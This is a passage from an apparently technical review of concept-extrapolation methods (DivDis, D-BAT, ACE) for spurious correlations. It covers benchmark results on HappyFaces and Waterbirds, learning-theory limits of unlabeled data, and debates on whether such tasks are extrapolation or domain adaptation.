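|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at its predicted mix rate, but moving between 50% and 100% lowered its score by less than two points. Removing the cross-type photographs altogether lowered it by between 10 and 13. So on realistic images, having some cross-type samples may matter much more than having the ideal proportion. The table has no row between 0% and 50%, so it doesn't show how few are enough.

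### More candidates and different networks

Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain on Waterbirds-CC when they increased the number of candidate models from two to five, although training more candidates should make it more likely that one of them is right. D-BAT's second model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1%, and the later models reached only about 45%. DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads, possibly because its loss averages over all pairs of heads and becomes hard to optimize. A different way of combining the pairs might help.

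More heads can help when there are more features to find. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label perfectly in the labeled data. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1% and on clothing from 62.5% to 66.1%. All four features varied independently in the unlabeled collages, so the samples were suitable for telling them apart, but the best accuracy on the hardest feature, the photographs, rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, barely above chance.

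The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of samples. On Waterbirds-CC, Benoit and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 70.5% from DivDis with ResNet50, a standard image network, pretrained to classify a large collection of labeled photographs. Without pretraining, the same network got 25.0%. A vision transformer, which has a different design, got 22.7% with the same kind of pretraining. The 70.5% is still well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues used a different release of the dataset and switched off the random image alterations that DivDis normally applies during training.

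They also showed that which network performs best depends on the unlabeled data. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two groups of five and made group membership the intended label. They also used two unintended rules for sorting the same photographs. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network with no built-in assumptions about images, tends to learn one, and ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, tends to learn the other. The labeled set contained about 12,000 photographs on which both unintended rules matched the intended label.

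There were two versions of the unlabeled set, each with about 24,000 photographs. In the first, the MLP's preferred rule was always wrong and ResNet18's was right half the time. In the second, the roles were reversed. D-BAT's accuracy on new photographs of the same kind as the unlabeled set was as follows:

| Unlabeled photographs | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's preferred rule is always wrong | 89.2% | 56.7% |
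| ResNet18's preferred rule is always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT trains its second model to disagree with its first on unlabeled photographs. If the first model has learned a rule that is always wrong on those photographs, disagreeing with it always gives the right answer. If the rule is right half the time, disagreeing with it is no better than guessing. The same photographs can therefore have a mix rate of 100% for a network that learned one rule and 50% for a network that learned another, so developers can't work out the relevant mix rate without knowing which unintended rule their network will learn.

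Benoit and colleagues built this case deliberately and compare it to an adversarial attack, so it shows how large the effect can be rather than its usual size. The effect was weaker with a vision transformer in place of the MLP. The transformer scored 76.4% on its favorable set and 68.1% on the other, while ResNet18 scored 58.1% and 79.0% on the same two sets. They ran the experiment only with D-BAT but expect DivDis to behave similarly.

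### Why each loss suits certain mix rates

Daniels and colleagues explain these preferences with *proper scoring*. A loss is proper if the true answer, here a pair of classifiers that matches the two human concepts exactly, gets the lowest possible value. If the loss isn't proper, some wrong pair scores better than the right one, so successful optimization produces classifiers that don't match the concepts.

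D-BAT's loss reaches its minimum only when the two models disagree on every unlabeled sample, so it is proper only at a mix rate of 100%. DivDis's loss reaches its minimum only when the classifiers' answers are independent. If the two concepts give a particular label to shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the unlabeled samples, independence means a mix rate of

$$r^* = p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2$$

This figure is 50% when each concept divides the samples evenly. In Daniels and colleagues' version of CelebA-CC, it is about 75%, because nearly all the cross-type photographs are of one kind and adding more of them changes the balance of labels. ACE's loss is proper at any mix rate, as long as its bounds don't exceed the true shares.

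Being proper is a weak guarantee. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training is also proper in this sense, since the right pair fits the labels perfectly. But a pair of identical classifiers that both use the wrong feature fits them perfectly too. ACE has a milder form of this problem when its bound is low. If half of the samples are cross-type and the bound is 0.1, a pair that disagrees confidently on only a fifth of the cross-type samples can get the same minimal loss as the right pair. Developers therefore want the highest bound that is still true.

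### The ACE experiments of 2025

Daniels and colleagues tested these predictions on six datasets with complete spurious correlations: points in a plane, digits joined to clothing, digits joined to vehicles, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC, and a language task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where negation words are the unintended cue. They set the mix rate of the target data to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and ran ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. The main score was the gain over ordinary training in accuracy on both concepts, so a method couldn't do well by learning only the intended one.

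At a mix rate of 10%, ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat every other method. Its score fell as the mix rate rose, even though cross-type samples became more plentiful, probably because the low bound required disagreement on only a tenth of the samples, however many were cross-type. With a bound of 0.5, ACE scored highest at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that, where the bound was false. DivDis had its best results at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. D-BAT's typical score was low at every mix rate, probably because in some of the datasets neither concept is much simpler than the other, so training doesn't strongly push its first model toward either one.

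The methods rank differently on worst-group accuracy for the intended concept. On the three realistic datasets, ACE with the higher bound did about as well as or better than every other method across the range of mix rates. A developer who cares about only one of the two concepts might therefore do better with a bound that is sometimes too high, which the theory doesn't predict.

The comparison probably favors ACE somewhat. Daniels and colleagues tuned the methods without target labels, mainly using the sum of the labeled and unlabeled losses on held-out data. This sum tracked test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE, but for DivDis and D-BAT it was a good guide only near the mix rates that suit them. D-BAT might have done better here with labeled validation data, which Pagliardini and colleagues had used to tune it. But a developer facing a new distribution wouldn't have such labels either,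 so tuning without them is more realistic.

### Estimating the mix rate

A developer using ACE must choose a bound without knowing the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues propose training ACE repeatedly with different bounds and comparing the loss on held-out data. As long as the bound is below the true mix rate, the heads can meet it by disagreeing on cross-type samples, and the loss should stay about the same. Once the bound is too high, the heads have to disagree on matched samples too, and the loss should rise. The developer then chooses the highest bound at which the loss is still low.

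They tried this on four image datasets, varying both the total bound and the share for the rarer direction. The signal was very strong on the two artificial datasets and moderately strong on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. To turn it into a rule, they picked the highest bound whose estimated loss fell within the lowest 20%. This worked reasonably well, but they had chosen the 20% threshold using the true mix rates and the test results, which a developer wouldn't have. They call the choice ad hoc and leave it to future work to test whether the threshold carries over to other datasets and models. The procedure also takes many training runs.

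The estimate of the mix rate is also accurate only if the heads have found the right features, because the held-out loss indicates how often the heads can disagree while the loss stays low. If they have learned to disagree about blur, and 30% of the unlabeled images are blurred, the loss could stay low up to a bound of 0.3 even if only 5% of the images are cross-type.

The estimate of the mix rate can replace a developer's guess, but both the estimate and the training need unlabeled samples from the target distribution.

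### Scores on HappyFaces

The HappyFaces benchmark focuses on low mix rates, where DivDis and D-BAT are weakest. In 2022, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* compared Aligned AI's own methods with DivDis and reported that Aligned AI's methods had the best results so far, with 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 between 0% and 30%.

Two identical classifiers would score 0.75. A score of 0.925 is 70% of the way from there to a perfect score, and 0.903 is 61%. This is real progress at a mix rate where DivDis performs badly. But at a 10% mix rate, a set of 1,000 images still contains about 100 on which face and word conflict. Many of the situations that worry AI safety researchers would be far rarer than that.

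### When the new situation is rare

The experiments so far changed the proportion of cross-type samples. The number of samples starts to matter when the proportion is so small that the set might contain none at all. If a situation makes up a fraction $q$ of the target distribution, and developers draw $N$ samples independently, the chance that they miss it completely is

$$(1-q)^N$$

A situation that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 random samples. Reducing that chance to 5% requires about $3/q$ samples, where $q$ is the situation's frequency. That is 30,000 samples in this example, and three million for a situation that occurs once in a million cases.

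Few experiments come near such numbers. One of the largest unlabeled sets in this research is from Camelyon17, a tumor detection task on which Lee and colleagues tested DivDis. The set has 600,030 images from a hospital that the labeled data didn't cover. A one-in-a-million situation would still have a 55% chance of being absent from a set of that size. The real chance could be higher, because the images are small patches of tissue sections. If a condition is specific to a patient, thousands of patches from other patients won't show it.

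Finding one example may not be enough, either. By default, ACE pseudo-labels $\lfloor N \cdot \bar r_g \rfloor$ samples in each direction, where $N$ is the number of samples and $\bar r_g$ is the bound for that direction. With 1,000 samples and a bound of 0.0005, the product is 0.5, which rounds down to zero. ACE then selects nothing, and its unlabeled loss does not push the heads to differ, even if the set contains a perfect example.

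In practice the limit is stricter, because ACE selects within each batch. With the batches of 64 that Daniels and colleagues used for images, the count is zero whenever the bound for a direction is below 1/64, or about 1.6%. Larger batches would lower the limit but would use more memory.

The variant of ACE that pools both directions rounds up instead, so it always selects at least one sample per batch. This avoids selecting zero, but it forces the heads to disagree about an ordinary image whenever a batch contains no cross-type images. If cross-type images make up one in 10,000, that happens in 99.4% of batches. One pass through 10,000 images takes about 156 batches, so it would force around 156 disagreements, of which about one would be about a cross-type image. Selecting from the whole set at once would help only if the heads already ranked the cross-type image first.

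DivDis and D-BAT don't round a count, but a rare situation still has almost no effect on their losses. In DivDis with balanced labels and fully confident heads, two identical heads have a mutual information of 0.693. If the heads separate the two concepts perfectly and the mix rate is one in 10,000, the mutual information falls only to 0.692. The reward for finding the right pair is negligible compared with what DivDis could gain by forcing disagreement on ordinary images. D-BAT's second model would likewise gain from the correct feature on only one image in 10,000.

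Even when the overall mix rate is adequate, a sample can miss rare situations. If a target distribution had 1,000 kinds of cross-type case, each occurring once in 10,000 inputs, together they would make up 10% of the distribution, the same mix rate at which the best method scored 0.925 on HappyFaces. A sample of 10,000 inputs would still miss about 370 of the 1,000 kinds. HappyFaces doesn't have this problem because it has only two kinds of cross-type image, and an algorithm that handles one unsmiling face marked HAPPY can probably handle the rest.

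Benoit and colleagues suggest that developers could try to collect unlabeled data with a particular mix rate. Lee and colleagues had done something similar in an experiment on detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in their chest, so a classifier could score well by detecting the drain and then fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Lee and colleagues chose their unlabeled X-rays so that half showed a drain. DivDis then raised the AUC on cases without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

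The gain was small. To balance the set, someone first had to identify drains as the unintended feature and record which X-rays showed them.

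## What can unlabeled samples tell a learner, and what can they not?

Suppose two developers have the same labeled and unlabeled images from HappyFaces. One wants an emotion detector, and the other wants software that reads text. If both run the same algorithm with the same random settings, they get the same classifier.

That classifier can't suit both of them. On a cross-type image, whichever answer it gives is right for one developer and wrong for the other. On a matched image, it is right for both or wrong for both. Let $r$ be the mix rate, and let $e$ be the share of target images that are matched and misclassified. The classifier's error rates for the two developers then satisfy

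$$\epsilon_{\text{expression}} + \epsilon_{\text{word}} = r + 2e \geq r$$

so at least one of them is $r/2$ or more. On the HappyFaces test images, where the mix rate is 50%, one developer gets an error rate of at least 25%. A million more unlabeled images wouldn't change this, since both developers would receive the same million.

This is a worst-case argument. If nine out of ten developers with such data wanted an emotion detector, a classifier that used the expression would do well on average. But a learner can't tell from the images what most developers want.

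A learner can avoid the problem by producing two classifiers, one for each concept. The correct label for one cross-type image is then enough to show which classifier the developer wants. A learner could also decline to answer on cross-type images, which would leave a share $r$ of the inputs unanswered. Either way, the learner has to recognize cross-type images, and unlabeled samples can help with that. They show that the expression and the word can vary separately, and they supply images for a person to label, but they contain no information about which feature the developer meant.

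### A tank detector that measured brightness

In an apocryphal story about the Pentagon, a neural network learned to tell photographs of tanks in forests from photographs of empty forests, then failed completely on new photographs. The photographers had taken all the tank pictures in one kind of weather and all the others in another, and the network had learned the color of the sky. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, describes how Aligned AI deliberately recreated this mistake by collecting pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and training a classifier that separated them perfectly.

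They then ran it on unlabeled pictures in which tanks and brightness were less closely correlated. They ranked 30 of these by how strongly the classifier favored "tank", and most of the pictures in the top half had no tank. Aligned AI's algorithm used the unlabeled pictures to produce a second classifier, which sorted them correctly. A person could tell what each classifier was using from the two pictures on which they differed most. The post gives no accuracy figures and doesn't explain the algorithm, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of performance.

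People could spot the mistake from the unlabeled pictures only because they knew what a tank was. If the team had wanted to sort photographs by weather, the same two pictures would have led them to keep the first classifier.

### What learning theory guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on a target distribution. One of their examples is a spam filter that developers train on the email of current users and want to adapt for a new user. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that the algorithm can produce, and let $U_S$ and $U_T$ be sets of $N$ unlabeled samples each, from the source and target distributions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

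$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12 \hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(U_S,U_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2N)+\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \lambda$$

The left side is the target error, which the developers want to know. On the right, $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the source error, which they can estimate from labeled data.

The next term, $\frac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, measures how much the source and target samples differ with respect to classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. Any two classifiers disagree on some share of the source samples and some share of the target samples, and the term is the largest gap between those shares over all pairs in $\mathcal{H}$. In HappyFaces, the expression rule and the word rule never disagree on the source distribution and disagree on a share $r$ of the target distribution. With plenty of samples, the term is therefore about $r$, provided that the source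 and target images otherwise look alike. Measuring it requires no labels. Developers can approximate divergences of this kind by training a classifier to tell source samples from target samples, since a larger divergence makes that task easier.

The square-root term accounts for having a finite number of samples. It depends on $d$, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set $\mathcal{H}$ is. With $d = 1{,}000$, 600,000 samples from each distribution and $\delta = 5\%$, the term is 0.86. The bound is then nearly useless, because no error rate can exceed 1. Large neural networks usually have VC dimensions far higher than 1,000.

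Finally, $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. A learner can't estimate it from unlabeled data, because it includes an error rate on the target distribution. In the spam example, $\lambda$ is small if one filter could suit both the current users and the new one. It may be large if the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else calls spam, but the new user's unlabeled email could look exactly the same in both cases.

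Knowing $\lambda$ exactly doesn't solve the HappyFaces problem. $\lambda$ is zero for both developers, because the expression rule makes no errors for one and the word rule makes none for the other. Every candidate hypothesis has zero source error, and the bound's other terms are the same for all classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, so the bound is the same for every candidate. At a mix rate of 10%, with unlimited samples, the upper bound on either candidate's error rate is 10% for both developers, which is exactly the wrong candidate's error rate.

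Labeled target data can close the gap. Ben-David and colleagues also analyze training on a weighted average of target and source error, with weight $\alpha$ on the target. This average differs from the true target error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda)$. The bound shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1, but the result then depends on the target labels, which may be very few.

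In the same year, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions would guarantee success without target labels. They considered three:

- The source and target inputs have similar distributions.
- Some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ has a low error on both.
- Any given input has the same chance of each label in both settings, an assumption known as *covariate shift*.

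They proved that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions. HappyFaces is a simple case in which the first assumption fails. The second and third hold for each developer, but one of the developers still gets an error rate of at least $r/2$. As the mix rate falls toward zero, the distributions become more similar and this unavoidable error shrinks to zero.

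The theorems also cover reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to labeled examples that resemble the target samples. Some pairs of tasks look identical to the learner, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one and makes it much worse in the other.

Unlabeled samples still provably help in some settings. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of samples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But in some of the settings they study, most of those samples can be unlabeled ones from the target distribution, and the learner needs no more labeled data than in ordinary learning. The assumptions in these settings already connect the labeled data to the target, and the unlabeled samples let the learner use that connection.

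### Diverse candidates can all be wrong

Training several candidates, only one of which has to be right, may not avoid these limits. A flexible network can fit the labeled images and still give almost any combination of answers on the unlabeled ones. With two classes and 100 unlabeled images, there are $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$. Benoit and colleagues point out that covering so many combinations might take an exponential number of candidates.

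Their Proposition 2 shows that requiring disagreement doesn't solve this. For $n$ target inputs and two classes, there is a set of $2n-1$ candidates in which any two agree on at most half of the inputs, and none of which is right on more than half. A case with four images shows how this can happen:

| Candidate | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
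| B | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| C | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| E | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| F | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| G | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

No two of these candidates agree on more than two images, so the set is as diverse as the proposition requires. All seven could fit the labeled data perfectly. Reversing all of candidate G's answers would produce a perfect classifier, but DivDis and D-BAT only choose among their candidates.

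The proposition proves that such a set exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. In practice, DivDis and D-BAT often find a useful feature with just two candidates. Disagreement alone can't explain this, so the methods must rely on further assumptions.

### The assumptions that fill the gap

D-BAT's derivation assumes that some function labels both the source and the target distribution correctly. Pagliardini and colleagues say that without this assumption, no one should expect a model to generalize. But the assumption is very weak because the derivation allows every possible labeling function, so a correct one always exists unless the same input needs different labels in the two distributions. The assumption holds for both HappyFaces developers, so it can't help choose between them. It also holds for death, because the brain-based definition gives the right answers for patients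 in 1900 and for heart transplant patients. Temperature is more difficult because it has two successors, so there may be no single correct labeling of the new cases.

D-BAT's worst-case limit on the first model's target error also becomes weaker if every function that fits the labeled data is allowed. One of those functions contradicts the first model on every target input that doesn't appear in the labeled data, so the limit is close to 100%. D-BAT's second model is informative only because real networks don't learn arbitrary functions.

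ACE relies on the more specific assumption that the boundaries of human concepts run through regions with few inputs, so borderline cases are rare. Daniels and colleagues appeal to the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, the conjecture that the structure of the world leads different learners to similar concepts. Training on confident pseudo-labels pushes the boundaries between classes toward these sparse regions.

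HappyFaces fits this assumption well. Its images form four clusters, one for each combination of face and word, and no image is halfway between HAPPY and SAD. If a boundary can't cut through a cluster, the learner has to give every image in a cluster the same answer. The labeled data settle two of the clusters, which leaves four possible rules for the other two:

| Rule | Unsmiling face, HAPPY | Smiling face, SAD |
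|---|---|---|
| Use the expression | Sad | Happy |
| Use the word | Happy | Sad |
| Happy if either feature is happy | Happy | Happy |
| Happy only if both features are happy | Sad | Sad |

This reduces the possibilities from $10^{30}$ to four, but the assumption can't narrow the choice further because all four boundaries run through empty regions. The last two rules disagree on every cross-type image, so D-BAT's loss is as low for this pair as for the pair that people would recognize. ACE's default version rejects the pair because it requires disagreements in both directions, and these two rules disagree in only one. The ACE variant that pools the directions lacks this requirement, so it doesn't rule the pair out.

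Many real concepts have less clear boundaries. Hair color in CelebA-CC, for example, varies gradually from blond to brown. Unintended features can also form clean clusters, as when two hospitals use different scanners, so a sparse boundary doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful. To keep the heads from using unrelated features, Daniels and colleagues suggest domain adaptation techniques, such as penalizing the distance between the source and target distributions. Too strong a penalty would be a mistake, since some of that distance comes from the cross-type images themselves.

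The remaining assumption is that the network's biases favor meaningful features. Benoit and colleagues found evidence that these biases shape the candidates. They scored how well rules fit the biases of a particular kind of network, and found that the diverse candidates from D-BAT and DivDis fit them, although the disagreement loss doesn't require this. This could explain why two candidates are sometimes enough, since the second is likely to be another rule the network learns easily rather than an arbitrary one from the table of seven.

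A rule that is easy for a network to learn isn't necessarily one that people care about. Benoit and colleagues compared networks on Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of object. For Office-Home, they trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on real-world photographs. The best network beat the second best by 10 to 20 percentage points, and no network was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph classification test, didn't reliably predict which network would do best. The network that ranked first on ImageNet did much worse than the best one, and the network that ranked third failed completely with DivDis on both datasets. Developers would therefore have trouble choosing the right network without labels from the target distribution.

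Of the three assumptions, the one about the network's biases does the most work, and it is also the hardest to check in advance.

Results on realistic shifts show that unlabeled data from the target distribution don't guarantee improvement, and suggest that they often help less than developers might hope. In 2021, Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues released WILDS 2.0, which added unlabeled data to eight datasets, including tissue slides, wildlife photographs, satellite images and product reviews. They tested several families of methods that use such data and found limited success. Most of these shifts don't involve complete spurious correlations, so the results don't directly test DivDis, D-BAT or ACE.

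### Can a learner extend a concept by labeling its own data?

A learner might try to extend its first labels by using them to classify a few harder cases, adding those cases to its training data and repeating the process. ACE's pseudo-labels are a limited form of this, but they add no information about which concept the developers intended, because ACE gives each selected image both possible answers, one for each head.

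*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers whether repeated self-labeling could extend a concept much further. It responds to the problem of Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), which is how to get an AI system to reveal what it has worked out about the world. In the main example, a *predictor* forecasts what cameras in a vault will record if a machine carries out a plan. A second program, the *reporter*, uses the predictor's internal calculations to report whether a diamond is still in the vault. People can label only an "easy set" of cases, such as plans that use just one of the vault's mechanisms.

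The post imagines a method with two guarantees. Its reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The new "yes" answers must therefore be right, so the developers can add them to the easy set and train a new predictor and reporter. If they can always find a suitable predictor while any cases remain, the process can stop only when the reporter answers every case correctly.

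The post treats this as a reason to doubt that any such method exists. It argues that extending a concept to unfamiliar situations depends on what people value, and that labels for easy questions about diamonds don't seem to contain that information. In one example, the organizers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots, and then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a valid license. The organizers could reasonably update the categories in several ways, and had to choose according to their goals. The post concedes that it has no formal proof of impossibility.

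One commenter thought the repetition distracted from a simpler argument. If two settings have the same labeled easy cases but differ in the correct answer to some further case, a reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to answer "no" to that case in both. This is another form of the argument about the two HappyFaces developers. A reply defending the post said that this argument would also rule out ordinary learning, because labels for cats and dogs always fit other questions too, yet classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs. People also learn each other's concepts from very few examples.

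The reply is right about what happens in practice, but the commenter was objecting to the claim of a guarantee. Classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs because their biases and the variety of their training images favor the distinction that people have in mind. In HappyFaces, people would find both distinctions natural, so a bias toward natural concepts can't determine which one is correct.

Other commenters argued that self-labeling can't create evidence. If a learner has already drawn every justified conclusion from its data, labels derived from those conclusions add nothing. Those defending the post accepted this but replied that it leaves open how much the original data contain. Repeated self-labeling might be a slow way of working out what the data already imply. How much they imply probably varies between concepts. The original HappyFaces data contain no information about which of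 the two features the developers want, but the original data for the diamond might settle many cases that people can't label themselves.

Even a method with useful data would face practical limits. If each new label has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, there is only a 37% chance that 100 new labels are all correct. A wrong label in the training data can then lead to more wrong labels. Defenders of the post proposed training several reporters on different sensors and keeping only the answers on which they agree. A commenter replied that even infinitely many reporters, each 99% reliable, would be no more reliable together if they all made the same mistakes.

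The process could also continue forever without reaching the difficult cases. Suppose the question is whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology, and the easy set contains simple essays of fewer than 100,000 characters. In each round, a reporter could learn to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It would classify more essays correctly each time but never learn to classify a longer essay with real content. Those responding for the post agreed that this was a problem and suggested that a stronger guarantee might have to cover some percentage of the remaining cases.

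Several commenters wanted the reporter to answer clear cases and decline the rest. In the paragliding example, the easy set contains pilots with both a license and experience, and pilots with neither. A system could detect this pattern and decline to judge someone with only one of the two. It wouldn't need information about which feature the organizers cared about, but it would need some bias toward considering licenses and experience rather than the pilots' first names. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE can help here if the unlabeled data include experienced pilots without licenses.

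Those defending the post replied that knowing where to stop also requires knowledge of people's values. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy but would starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would still serve every purpose its owner cares about. A system would therefore have to treat the same change as harmless for the diamond but fatal for the dog. Unlabeled veterinary records wouldn't help, because none would describe a mirror-image dog.

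## Is this extrapolation, or adaptation to a known shift?

HappyFaces algorithms train on unlabeled examples of every combination of face and word before they are tested. In a comment on *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, the AI safety researcher Koen Holtman questioned whether such a task still involves unfamiliar situations. Aligned AI's definition of concept extrapolation sounded to him like the established problem of keeping a system reliable when its inputs no longer resemble its training data, but the benchmark reminded him more of clustering, in which an algorithm sorts unlabeled data into groups of similar items.

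### Holtman's four clusters

Holtman described a simple way to produce the two classifiers:

1. Sort the unlabeled images into four clusters, ignoring the labeled ones.
2. Find the two clusters that match the labeled images. Cluster A contains smiling faces marked HAPPY, and cluster B contains unsmiling faces marked SAD.
3. Call the two remaining clusters C and D.
4. Build one classifier that answers "happy" for A and C and "sad" for B and D. Build another that answers "happy" for A and D and "sad" for B and C.

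If C contains the smiling faces marked SAD, the first classifier sorts by expression and the second by word. The labels only identify A and B, and everything else comes from the unlabeled images.

The clustering is the weak step. Faces also differ in age, hair and lighting, so an algorithm looking for four groups might sort them by age and hair color. Holtman didn't expect his procedure to win the benchmark, because the clustering ignores useful information in the labels. He suggested semi-supervised clustering, in which labeled examples indicate what two of the clusters look like. He also thought that if plain clustering did badly, that would suggest two classifiers aren't enough to prepare for every way a model's features might stop occurring together.

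DivDis, D-BAT and ACE use the labels more fully than Holtman's procedure does. Every candidate has to fit the labeled images, which rules out hair color unless it happens to predict the label. But we can't tell from HappyFaces how much this matters, because it has only one labeled set. An algorithm that ignored the labels and found the two most obvious ways to divide the images might do just as well on it.

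Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, describe the same difficulty in the neighboring field of category discovery, where an algorithm gets some labeled and some unlabeled images and has to group all the unlabeled ones, including any from categories that the labels don't cover. Most benchmarks have labels for only one way of grouping the images, so it is hard to tell whether a model is using the labels or just clustering.

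One could run a similar check on HappyFaces by adding a red or blue border to every image. In one labeled set, the word would match the expression and the border would be random. A second labeled set would swap the roles of word and border, while the unlabeled images would stay the same. A method that uses the labels should return a word classifier for the first set and a border classifier for the second, whereas plain clustering would produce the same groups both times.

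### How the DivDis and D-BAT papers describe the problem

Lee and colleagues call the DivDis setting "close to transductive learning", and their formal definition supports the description. It treats two classifiers $f$ and $g$ as equivalent if

$$f(x) = g(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

where $D$ is the set of unlabeled target images. The purpose is to make the search manageable, since comparing two finite lists of answers is much easier than comparing two functions over all possible images. But if $D$ contains no cross-type images, the expression rule and the word rule count as a single hypothesis, even though they would give different answers to the first cross-type image that the system met in use. Lee and colleagues also write that the unlabeled set can be seen as specifying which differences between functions matter most. Developers who choose the samples are therefore choosing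 where to look for ambiguity.

The DivDis problem statement also assumes *subpopulation shift*, meaning that the source and target distributions mix the same kinds of data in different proportions. HappyFaces fits this description, with two of its four kinds of image making up 0% of the labeled set. The problem statement does not cover kinds of images that appear in neither distribution.

The D-BAT paper is less consistent. Pagliardini and colleagues first write that the test distribution is "not known during training", but later assume that they have unlabeled samples from it. These statements are compatible if "not known" means that developers have neither the correct labels nor a full description of the distribution. But developers with thousands of samples from a shifted distribution know a lot about the shift, so this setting, like the formal version of concept extrapolation, is domain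 adaptation.

### Replies to the objection

In the same comment thread, Holtman also wrote that a company buying an alignment product would want it to include engineers' knowledge of the problem, even if using it on the benchmark counted as cheating. Rebecca Gorman of Aligned AI agreed, and explained that HappyFaces was a toy model of monitoring systems already in use. The method would run on top of a model engineers had trained and were monitoring, and would help them detect and correct unexpected model splintering. Holtman accepted this as a good way to frame it.

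If the aim is monitoring, using unlabeled deployment data is not a flaw, since a deployed system collects such data anyway. But the correction comes only after the system has encountered the new situation and perhaps made mistakes there. That may be tolerable for sorting photographs, but it is harder to accept in the examples that open Aligned AI's post, where an AI prescribes medicine or rescues people from disasters without supervision.

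Armstrong gave a different defense in an email that Nate Soares published in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. Armstrong argued that AI systems tend to learn simple stand-ins for a goal because these work well in typical environments. When the AI becomes smarter or its environment changes, it develops a more complicated model of the world, and the stand-in no longer matches the goal. Aligned AI wanted the AI's goal to update along with its world model. In HappyFaces, the labeled images represent the typical environment and the unlabeled images the more complicated world model. Producing two candidate classifiers is the first step of the update.

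On this view, a more capable AI would supply its own unlabeled data by learning about the world, so nobody would have to collect samples of the deployment distribution. The comparison with HappyFaces is loose, because its unlabeled images are the same kind of object as the labeled ones, with familiar parts in new combinations, while a richer world model might describe things in entirely different terms. The introduction to the AXRP interview with Armstrong has an example of each: recognizing a hot dog in a novel combination of sausage and bread, and extending the concept of mass after learning about special relativity. HappyFaces is much more like the hot dog example.

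Defenders can also point out that the methods form their candidate classifiers without target labels. For example, the learner gets no labels for smiling faces marked SAD, yet it produces a classifier that gets these images right. This does extend the original labels to new cases, but Holtman's four-cluster procedure does the same, so it doesn't distinguish the task from clustering.

Some of the methods' supporters see the role of unlabeled data as an advantage. Leask and colleagues write that gathering more of it leads to better hypotheses and helps people understand the earlier ones, as it did when their tank detector turned out to measure brightness. A footnote to the HappyFaces post acknowledges a limitation. A fully Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every hypothesis, would assign some probability to both expression and text before seeing any ambiguous image, whereas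 Aligned AI's approach produces the two hypotheses only when unlabeled images make them relevant.

### Three senses of extrapolation

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different achievements.

| What the learner goes beyond | Example | Which methods do this |
|---|---|---|
| The labeled data | Classifying a smiling face marked SAD after training on unlabeled images of that kind | DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, given suitable samples |
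| All the inputs it has seen, labeled or not | Classifying photographs of cross-type faces after seeing cross-type faces only in cartoons | D-BAT and DivDis in a few experiments; ACE's definition and guarantees don't cover it |
| Every situation that its developers foresaw | Deciding what counts as happiness in a being without a face | None has shown this |

These methods can fairly be called extrapolation in the first sense. Holtman's objection concerns the second sense, and it is correct for HappyFaces, where only the proportions change between the unlabeled images and the test. Even Aligned AI's held-out test set is similar in composition to the public validation set.

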